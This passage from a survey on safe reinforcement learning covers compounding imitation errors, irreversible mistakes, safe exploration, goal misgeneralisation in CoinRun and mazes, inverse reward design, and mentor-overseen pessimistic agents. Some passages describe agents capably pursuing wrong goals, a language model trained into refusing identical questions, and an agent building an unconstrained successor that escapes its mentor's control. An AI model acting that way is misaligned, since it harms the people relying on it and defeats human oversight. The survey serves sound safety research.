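The guarantee for cloning also relies on the clone matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A clone can do this when it chooses among a few buttons, but a steering angle will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then compound much faster than the quadratic bound allows. They studied systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. Even so, in some tasks, the errors of any clone with a smooth, deterministic policy are larger in use than on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. As an illustration, a one-millimetre error that grew by 10% per step would reach almost 14 metres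 after 100 steps.

In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems steady but would imitate either expert poorly. A smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors grow there. The argument holds only if the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with computations too slow for practical use.

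In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both produced larger errors than the clones at first, but those errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. The best learned policies carried out four or eight predicted actions in a row before observing the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which fits the idea that a clone fails because small errors take it to states missing from its data. If the system is unstable, though, no method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its clones did not fall further behind on longer walks.

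### The helicopter clone

García and Fernández encountered this problem when they tried to clone a controller that kept a simulated helicopter hovering safely, though far from optimally. They recorded 100 episodes, storing each state with the action the controller took, which gave 600,000 cases. At each step, the clone found the stored state nearest to its current one and repeated the action stored with it. It crashed the helicopter continually, even with that many cases to draw on.

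García and Fernández attribute the failure to an accumulation of small errors. The state varies continuously and the helicopter's motion is partly random, so no flight exactly repeats an earlier one. The nearest stored state always differs slightly from the current one, and its action differs from what the teacher would do now. Over an episode, these differences add up and carry the helicopter far from every stored case. There, the clone's action differs greatly from the teacher's, and the helicopter is much more likely to reach an error state. García and Fernández conclude that a perfect copy would need infinitely many cases.

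The length of the episodes makes this plausible. If the clone had only a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of leaving familiar states for good, it would get through a 6,000-step episode without doing so only about once in 400 attempts. A hovering helicopter is also unstable, since a small tilt grows unless the pilot corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues found no general way to avoid the problem in unstable systems.

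But the evidence is thin. García and Fernández call the trial informal and report neither a crash rate nor the helicopter's distance from its stored cases before it crashed. The clone may have crashed while still close to stored states because copying the nearest case is too crude for hovering. Distances that rose steadily before each crash would favour their explanation. Their own algorithm gives control to the teacher rather than the clone in unknown states.

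### Mistakes that later success cannot offset

A cloned policy that drifts off course can recover if it gets help in time, but some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, are permanent. Most theoretical guarantees about learning do not account for such mistakes.

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between the reward a reference policy would have collected and the reward the agent did collect, and typically want the average regret per step to approach zero as the number of steps grows. Trial and error can achieve this when mistakes have limited effects. Suppose an agent tries each of 1,000 actions once, loses at most 1 point each time, and then always takes the best one. Its total regret is at most 1,000 points, so after a million steps it averages at most 0.001 points per step. But if a delivery robot falls down a staircase on its tenth step and never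 works again, it loses the reward of every later step, and its average regret never approaches zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm. Some guarantees assume that someone returns the agent to its starting state after each episode. Others assume that no action has irreversible effects.

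*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious form of the assumption. Some theorists compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent reaches, and ignore the better states that policy would have reached if it had acted from the start. By that standard, a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs counts as performing perfectly, because no policy could obtain any reward from that state.

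Plaut and his co-authors use a small problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why some such assumption is necessary. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by choosing one, and then it cannot go back.

No learning rule does well in both versions of this problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and goes left with probability p. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if Heaven is on the left and pT if Heaven is on the right. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so in one of the two worlds the expected regret per step is at least 1/2, however long the agent continues. If someone reset the agent after each choice, it would make at most one mistake.

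The problem deliberately leaves out the kind of clue a real robot usually has, such as a depth camera reading that shows a drop or data from a similar staircase. A guarantee that covers irreversible errors must rely on such information or on someone the agent can ask. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor.

### Why guaranteed optimality requires trying everything

If an agent also had a third action that kept it where it is for a middling reward, it would have to decide whether to try the other two at all. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that asymptotic optimality, an attractive guarantee, removes this choice because it requires the agent to keep exploring.

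The guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality, is that in any environment a computer program could describe, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. The environment can have infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. The proof also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.

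Under these conditions, the agent will, with probability 1, try every computable rule for choosing actions in every situation that recurs forever. It will follow each rule from each such situation for any given number of steps, and will do so infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the delivery robot drives down a certain staircase five times and then never again. A computer program could describe a world that matches everything the robot has observed, but in which a sixth descent brings maximal reward forever. Because the robot never makes the sixth descent, it never observes anything that distinguishes this world from its own. If it were in that world, it would therefore pass up the best course of action forever. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers that world too, so the robot cannot stop at five descents or any other finite number.

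If each attempt at something carries at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as attempts continue. The only exception is an agent that, after some time, no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent as incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. A weaker form of optimality, which concerns averages over time, leads to nearly the same result.

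The theorem sets no deadline, so destruction might come only after an extremely long time. The theorem also depends on how many worlds the guarantee of optimality covers. A designer who guarantees good performance only in ordinary office buildings can exclude the world in which a sixth fall brings bliss, so the robot has no need to test that possibility. Cohen and colleagues reply that the real world doesn't fit the simple models in which one can rule out such possibilities, so they expect the difficulty to remain as agents improve. The theorem suggests that a very general guarantee of optimality is undesirable, but it doesn't show that every learning agent will destroy itself.

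An agent can also give up the promise. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has two actions and maximises its expected discounted reward. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 at every step from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the date never comes. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5 for always playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the probability that the action will never give a reward at 102 in 103 or higher. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, and it will never find out if the rewards start at step 101. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring in this way.

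### Keeping a way back

An agent could explore only where it can undo the results, rather than try everything or stop for good. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They compare such an agent to a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift to take her back up. Many exploration algorithms instead give the agent a bonus for entering states it has rarely visited, which makes sense if it can always return.

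The definition starts from a home state s₀ and a moment, usually random, at which somebody recalls the agent. The agent follows its exploration policy πₒ until the recall and a return policy πᵣ afterwards. Exploration is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

P(agent reaches s₀ | πₒ until the recall, then πᵣ) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance in the world and the agent's uncertainty about what kind of world it is in. The user chooses δ, because an agent can rarely be certain of returning.

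A single return policy has to work across the worlds that the agent considers possible. Suppose the robot enters a room with two exits, one leading back to the depot and the other to a dead end, and each door locks behind it. A way home certainly exists, but if the robot cannot tell the exits apart, it has only a 50% chance of choosing the right one, so the room is unsafe for any δ above 0.5. With a floor plan, the room would be safe. If the doors did not lock, the robot could try both exits and would lose only a minute by not having the plan. The danger here requires both ignorance and an error that the robot cannot undo.

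Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety in this sense is a property of policies rather than states, much as risk is for Geibel and Wysotzki. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The paper's algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The paper tests it on a simulated rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map.

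| Required probability of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution improved exploration, but too much slowed the rover down. The rover figures come from one stretch of terrain, and a safety requirement of 0.70 still allows a 30% chance of never returning. In randomly generated grid worlds, the safety requirement also increased the share of the map the agent explored.

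Even at δ = 0.98, the rover did as badly as with no requirement when it planned with the average of all the terrains it considered possible. A later method, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), starts from states known to be safe and expands cautiously from there. It offers similar guarantees of return with less computation.

Without craters, the ordinary explorer's preference for unfamiliar ground would have been harmless and probably efficient. An agent learning a video game can likewise lose thousands of times, because a new game begins after each loss. Unfamiliar states are therefore dangerous only where some errors are irreversible or seriously harmful. Harm has to be considered separately because an agent can cause it and still be able to return to where it started, like a robot that knocks someone over in a corridor and then drives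 back to its depot. An action may also be irreversible but harmless, such as handing over a parcel.

Avoiding every unfamiliar state forever also has drawbacks. If the delivery robot never enters a new corridor that would save a minute on each of forty daily trips, it wastes forty minutes a day and never learns that the corridor is faster. Not having explored the corridor can also become dangerous later. When building work closes the usual route, the robot has to use the new corridor with no more information than it had on its first day, and perhaps with a heavier load or more people around.

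An agent can sometimes learn about a state before entering it. In a shorter version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel describe a grid of squares of different heights, where an agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. The agent sees the heights of the squares next to its own. At first it rules out some moves because the squares it has seen offer no certain way back. After looking at the surrounding squares from safer positions, it may find a return path, and the same move then counts as safe.

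## Capable pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar states

The harms described so far come from poor actions, as when an agent overrates something it has never tried, drifts off course or enters a place it cannot leave. An agent can also act skilfully in an unfamiliar state and still do harm, if the goal it pursues there differs from the one its designers intended.

Suppose that in the old building every parcel went to the post room, which had the only blue door. The delivery robot earned reward only for correct deliveries, so the reward was sound, but driving to the blue door earned the same reward as driving to the address on the label. In the new building, the only blue door leads to the boiler room. The robot makes no driving errors as it steers around people, takes the lift to the basement and leaves a box of medicine beside a hot boiler.

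*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the robot's situation in the old building, where two goals lead to the same behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If an agent then keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

### The agent that ran past the coin

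*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

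Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still ran through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

This failure can be hard to see from the score alone, because the coin is often in the agent's path. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way and found that it picked up the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

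"Move right" and "go to the end wall" would both explain this behaviour. To find out which explanation was correct, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The agent's critic, a second learned part that estimates the value of each state and guides the policy during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin did not significantly change the estimate. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected the value estimates would have misjudged where the agent was heading.

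Formally, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a device that merely reacts to its inputs. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a small grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for one that had memorised a route and moved randomly elsewhere.

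They argue that this kind of failure might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents. They did not show this experimentally. The CoinRun agent only missed its 10 points, and it still avoided monsters well. Whether a wrong goal raises risk in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense depends on where it leads the agent. If the new building's blue door had led to an empty office, the robot would still have pursued the wrong goal, but without harming anyone.

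### Which goal an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute goal must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Both conditions are common. Whether the agent learns the substitute depends on the learning method, which may favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that yield reward more often.

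Their "Keys and Chests" maze illustrates the second preference. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Only the ratio of keys to chests was new to the agent, so a novelty measure applied to one screen at a time might have detected little change.

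Variety in training helps if it is the right kind. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the training mazes spread the cheese across quite a large region.

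Designers can also change how often the agent practises on levels that distinguish the true goal from its substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared random sampling with methods that favour levels on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have earned. Levels that distinguish the two goals are often of this kind. In a version of the cheese maze where only 1% of the underlying levels did so, random sampling failed, but all the other methods produced the right goal. These methods still need some distinguishing levels, so somebody must include them.

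The feature that needs varying is hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which it had never seen.

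Brown and Young found that an agent's choices among unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training rewarded a consistent ranking of them. They gave each object a score based on some of the agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would usually pick in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also continued to influence choices after the second. Behaviour in unfamiliar states can therefore be orderly and, given enough knowledge of the training history, partly predictable, without necessarily being what the designer wanted.

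Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an extreme case with a language model. They first taught it to imitate the characters "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B questions, which were identical apart from the label, from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected Alice, who refuses those labelled B. Barzdukas and colleagues call the setup deliberately simple and offer it as proof that such failures can exist. It is weak evidence about unfamiliarity in particular, because the model had already seen label B while learning to imitate the characters.

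### Why a request for help can come too late

If an agent could detect that a situation is unfamiliar and call for help, a wrong goal might do little harm. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever a warning signal crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

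Five of the signals measured how undecided the agent's policy was, for example by the probability of its top action. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from training data so that they could compare signals at equal rates of asking. For example, an agent might ask whenever its top action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps, which would make it ask about 20% of the time.

With each of the five signals, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help. But it asked for help most often at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin mid-level. One plausible explanation is that a policy that moves right still had an obvious next action at the coin, which was to keep moving right, so it was not undecided there. Standing at the wall while the game continued was new, because in training reaching the wall also meant touching the coin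 and finishing the level.

Trinh and colleagues next tried a separate anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which scores how far an observation lies from the centre of the training observations. With the raw image, it barely outperformed the five earlier signals, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. It did better with the agent's features, which are the numbers that the later layers of the agent's network compute from the image. Even so, its requests did not correlate with the appearance of a coin.

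Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five signals based on indecision and did about as well as the detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin. Because random requests improved results at least as much as the other signals did, the other signals' improvement over no help is poor evidence that they detected the problem.

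Trinh and colleagues tested how much better the timing could be by training a policy on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. This is unrealistic in practice but gives an upper benchmark. With access to the screen, the policy far outperformed every other method. It called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. A second version, which received only the agent's own features, called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). This version tended to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay.

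Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin. In training, the coin's position gave no information beyond what the wall already provided, so representing it would not have helped the network. If so, a warning signal computed from those features cannot detect a change in the coin's position. The robot could likewise have learned to ignore labels, in which case an unusual address would not change its network's response.

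In a game, late help from the expert may still be able to lead the agent back to the coin, but it cannot undo an irreversible error. The CoinRun result covers one game and one training method, but it shows that an agent's success can depend on an unfamiliar feature that is too small, or too irrelevant to past rewards, to be detected as unfamiliar.

### A reward written without lava in mind

In CoinRun, the agent learned a different goal even though the reward was right. An agent may also faithfully pursue a reward that is wrong in states its designer never considered.

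*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function for the grass and dirt paths she expects, but the robot then encounters lava. Alice never chose a value for lava, so the value her reward function assigns it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

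The proposed solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, rather than as its definition. The evidence comes from the environment she had in mind. A designer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there, which gives

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × G)

where G is the amount of *true* reward that an agent following the written reward would earn in the training environment, and b expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment contains no lava, changing the true value of lava leaves G unchanged. The written reward therefore provides no information about lava, and the agent remains as uncertain about it as before. It does learn about grass, because a different value for grass would have made other behaviour desirable.

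This uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if the planning method accounts for it. Suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes 6 steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. The robot considers it equally likely that a lava square adds a further −10, 0 or +10 points.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward, with lava at 0 | 14 | 10 |
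| Average over the three values | 14 | 10 |
| Worst of the three values | −6 | 10 |

Averaging over the three values leads the robot into the lava, just as following the written reward does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route that is best under the worst plausible reward.

They tested the method in grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple version, the agent had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers per square, none of which directly indicated lava. In both versions, the cautious agent generally avoided lava when the written reward was a direct function of the sensor readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as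 target.

Another test resembled the coin and the wall in that two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but disagreed about some squares at test time. The literal agent relied on the sensor that its written reward happened to use, whereas the cautious agent headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. An agent can therefore handle an ambiguous goal if it takes both interpretations into account, which the CoinRun network did not do.

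The drawback is that the agent avoids unfamiliar terrain whether it is good or bad. If the red squares in the example were gold worth 10 points each, the robot would still take the detour for 10 points, even though the direct route would earn 34. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the agent should ask the designer. The method also requires at least one candidate reward that is close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, there might be no simple weighting of those values that expresses "avoid lava".

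### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose treating novelty as a warning. In a new situation, the agent may harm itself because its model of the world is wrong, or work against people because the reward no longer matches what they want. They describe novelty as "a cue to both kinds of danger", and an agent that avoids novelty does not have to determine which danger it faces.

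Their idealised Bayesian agent gives a weight to every world-model that a computer program could express and updates the weights as it gains experience. It chooses the plan with the highest expected value, where value is a weighted average of future rewards. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a very low reward, −L, which it never receives. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, could lose a great deal.

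Let L be 99. A familiar course is worth 0.9. A novel scheme is worth 1 unless it leads to −99 from then on, and the agent gives that outcome a probability of p. The scheme's value is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

which falls below 0.9 once p exceeds 0.1%. If the worst conceivable reward were 0, the value would be 1 − p, and the agent would accept any risk up to 10%.

| Probability of the worst outcome | Value of the scheme if the worst reward is −99 | Value if the worst reward is 0 |
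|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 2% | −1 | 0.98 |
| 10% | −9 | 0.90 |

The agent is less cautious when the familiar course is worth less. If that course were worth only 0.5, the agent would accept a risk of up to 0.5%, five times as much.

The agent can refuse a scheme only if it has a better alternative, and in a completely unfamiliar situation it may not have one. An override therefore lets a mentor choose the next action whenever the value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less. In the example, this happens when every available plan has at least a 2% chance of leading to −99. Mentors also take over at random times, for longer stretches, so that the agent can learn from courses of action it would never try by itself. There may be several mentors, who can be people or trusted programs.

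### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem, on capability, compares the agent with its best mentor, leaving aside mentors that it almost never consults. In the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than if that mentor took over grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero. The expected total number of times the override hands control to a mentor is also finite, because the agent becomes steadily more confident that familiar courses of action will not bring −L.

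The share of time that mentors are in control shrinks towards zero, but it can do so slowly. Under the schedule in the proof, a random takeover begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. A practical agent would presumably need a different schedule, and the proof would have to be redone for it.

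The second theorem, which concerns safety, implies that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can describe.

1. Take an event that has never happened, such as the robot driving onto the roof. A short program can read the robot's history and stop at the first moment when this occurs.
2. The agent considers every computable world. One of these matches its experience exactly until the event and then gives −L forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this world.
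3. The weight of such worlds depends on the length of the program, and each additional bit halves it. An event with a short description therefore leaves a noticeable probability of −L.
4. If L is large enough, this probability pulls the value of any action that completes the event down to −1 or less. The agent's own planning is in control only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never picks such an action.

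If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that does not depend on the event. This means L must be at least about a million when K + C is 20 bits, and about 10^18 when it is 60 bits. The designers have to choose L, which limits how complicated a catastrophe the guarantee covers, but they don't need to list the events or know which ones would be catastrophic.

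The agent can become less cautious about an event once mentors have caused it. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the theorem guarantees that the agent's own planning causes none of the first 36 occurrences, but it may cause later ones. If an event with a sufficiently short description happens by accident, the same reasoning makes every plan look bad to the agent, so a mentor takes over and can shut the agent down.

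### An earlier pessimist

The proposal simplifies an agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models.

Suppose such an agent assigns 98% probability to a world in which the novel scheme is worth 1 and 2% to a world in which it is worth 0. The familiar course is worth 0.9 in both. With β = 0.95, the first world's probability exceeds β, so the agent ignores the second world and adopts the scheme. With β = 0.99, it must also consider the second world, so it stays with the familiar course. The agent therefore either ignores a possible disaster or plans as if it will happen, whereas Golden Handcuffs weighs the disaster by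 its probability.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Planning for the worst of the most probable worlds | Averaging over worlds that allow a reward of −L |
| When a mentor acts | When the mentor might do much better, judged by random sampling, or when the worst-case value is 0 | When the best plan is worth −1 or less, and at random times |
| Performance | At least as good as one mentor in the limit, with no rate | Close to the best of several mentors or better, with a known rate |
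| Safety | Probably never the first to cause the event, if β is close enough to 1 | Never the first to cause it, if L is large enough |

The older guarantee is only probabilistic, and making a violation unlikely can require a β very close to 1. The chance of a violation is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial weight on the world in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led experience could raise the relevant weights first.

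Neither agent merely copies its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β, so it can improve on the mentor just by changing how often it takes familiar actions.

### Limits of avoiding novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. The first visit to a room with a green carpet has a description about as short as the first drive onto the roof, so the agent may leave both to a mentor. If a short program can describe a result that no mentor could achieve, the agent can't achieve it either.

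Safety also depends entirely on the mentors, who have to avoid catastrophes even when they take over partway through something the agent or another mentor began. In addition, the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

No computer can run the agent exactly as defined. Cohen and Hutter's approach can restrict the world-models to programs that run within set limits, but the result is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest neural networks might approximate the ideal, and say experiments will have to show whether an acceptable balance between safety and performance exists.

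The CoinRun results suggest a problem with approximating the ideal pessimistic agent. The ideal agent considers every distinction that a program could draw from its complete record, including the few pixels that show a misplaced coin. The network that Trinh and colleagues studied had discarded information about the coin because the coin's position had never affected the reward. A pessimistic agent that relied on similar features would not detect anything unfamiliar about a coin in the middle of the level, and would run past it despite its pessimism.

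## Defining risk as distance from known states

To use novelty as a warning, an agent must be able to measure it. In 2012, García and Fernández proposed a measure they called risk, which is 0 if a state is close to one the agent remembers and 1 if it isn't. They computed it directly from the state, without first passing the state through a neural network that might discard an important detail. They described their definition as completely different from earlier notions of risk.

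### From stored cases to risk

The agent keeps a list of cases, called a case base. Each case holds a state the agent has encountered, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. A state is a list of n numbers. For the simulated helicopter, n is 12, and the numbers describe its velocity, position, rotation and orientation.

When the agent meets a state x, it computes the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance to each stored state xⱼ:

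d(x, xⱼ) = √((x₁ − xⱼ₁)² + … + (xₙ − xⱼₙ)²)

It then compares the smallest of these distances with a threshold θ. If the nearest stored state lies within θ, x is a known state and the agent takes the action stored with that neighbour. Otherwise x is an unknown state. The agent retrieves no case, so it has no action to take. The risk function is

risk(x) = 0 if the smallest distance is below θ, and 1 otherwise

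The method assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions in them have similar effects.

Suppose the delivery robot's state consists of its position along a corridor in metres and its speed in metres per second. A staircase begins at 8.5 metres. The threshold is 1, and the robot has stored three cases:

- at 2 metres, moving at 1 metre per second: keep this speed
- at 5 metres, moving at 1 metre per second: brake gently
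- at 8 metres, standing still: leave the motors off

The table gives the result for three new states.

| New state | Distance to the nearest case | Risk | Action retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 metres, 1.4 metres per second | 0.5 | 0 | Keep this speed |
| 3.5 metres, 1 metre per second | 1.5 | 1 | None |
| 8 metres, 0.9 metres per second | 0.9 | 0 | Leave the motors off |

In the second state, the robot is on an ordinary stretch of floor between two known places. In the third, it is rolling towards the stairs with its motors off. Lowering θ to 0.6 would make the third state unknown, but the second would remain unknown. No threshold classifies both correctly, because the harmless state is further from the stored cases than the dangerous one.

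The idea of calling a teacher whenever a state is too far from stored experience goes back at least to a robot controller that Hailu and Sommer published in 1998, which García and Fernández describe in their 2015 survey. The controller's network started with no units in its input layer, and each unit added later covered a sphere of fixed width in the space of possible inputs. If a new state was further than this width from the nearest unit, the controller treated the state as novel, asked a teacher for an action and added a unit there.

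### Measuring risk without accidents

An agent that learns Geibel and Wysotzki's probability from experience has to reach error states repeatedly. If the risk of a corridor is 1 in 100, the agent falls about ten times in 1,000 trips, and its estimate still has a standard error of about a third of the true value.

García and Fernández ran a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method as a comparison. It learned the risk function only after about 3,000 episodes of helicopter flight and about 6,000 of balancing a pole. In a business simulation, where failure meant bankruptcy, there were too few bankruptcies for it to learn the function at all. Such a method takes longer to learn what causes accidents when accidents are rarer.

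Distance from stored cases avoids this problem. The agent can compute it at the first step, without a past accident or a list of error states. The distance doesn't depend on the reward function either.

The drawback is that this definition does not give a probability of harm. García and Fernández connect the two definitions by assuming that the policy built from the cases is safe, meaning that it leads from any known state only to other known states, none of which is an error state. If the policy is safe in this sense, a known state has risk 0 under both definitions, and all error states are unknown.

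The risk value of 1 for unknown states has no similar support. The paper's diagram of the state space shows both harmless states and error states in the unknown region. The agent's policy also gives no action for an unknown state, so the probability of an accident there is undefined until something else takes control.

### How PI-SRL explores

In PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), García and Fernández use a baseline controller as a fallback policy, which acts in unknown states because the agent's own policy isn't trusted there. They assume that this controller can demonstrate the task safely, and that its actions in unknown states make errors less likely and lead back to known states. They also assume that it performs far from optimally, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. The controllers they used were simple and automatic.

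In the first stage, the agent copies the baseline. The case base starts empty, so the baseline acts at first, and the agent stores each state with the baseline's action. When a new state is within θ of a stored case, the agent repeats the stored action; otherwise the baseline acts. If the case base grows beyond a set maximum, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

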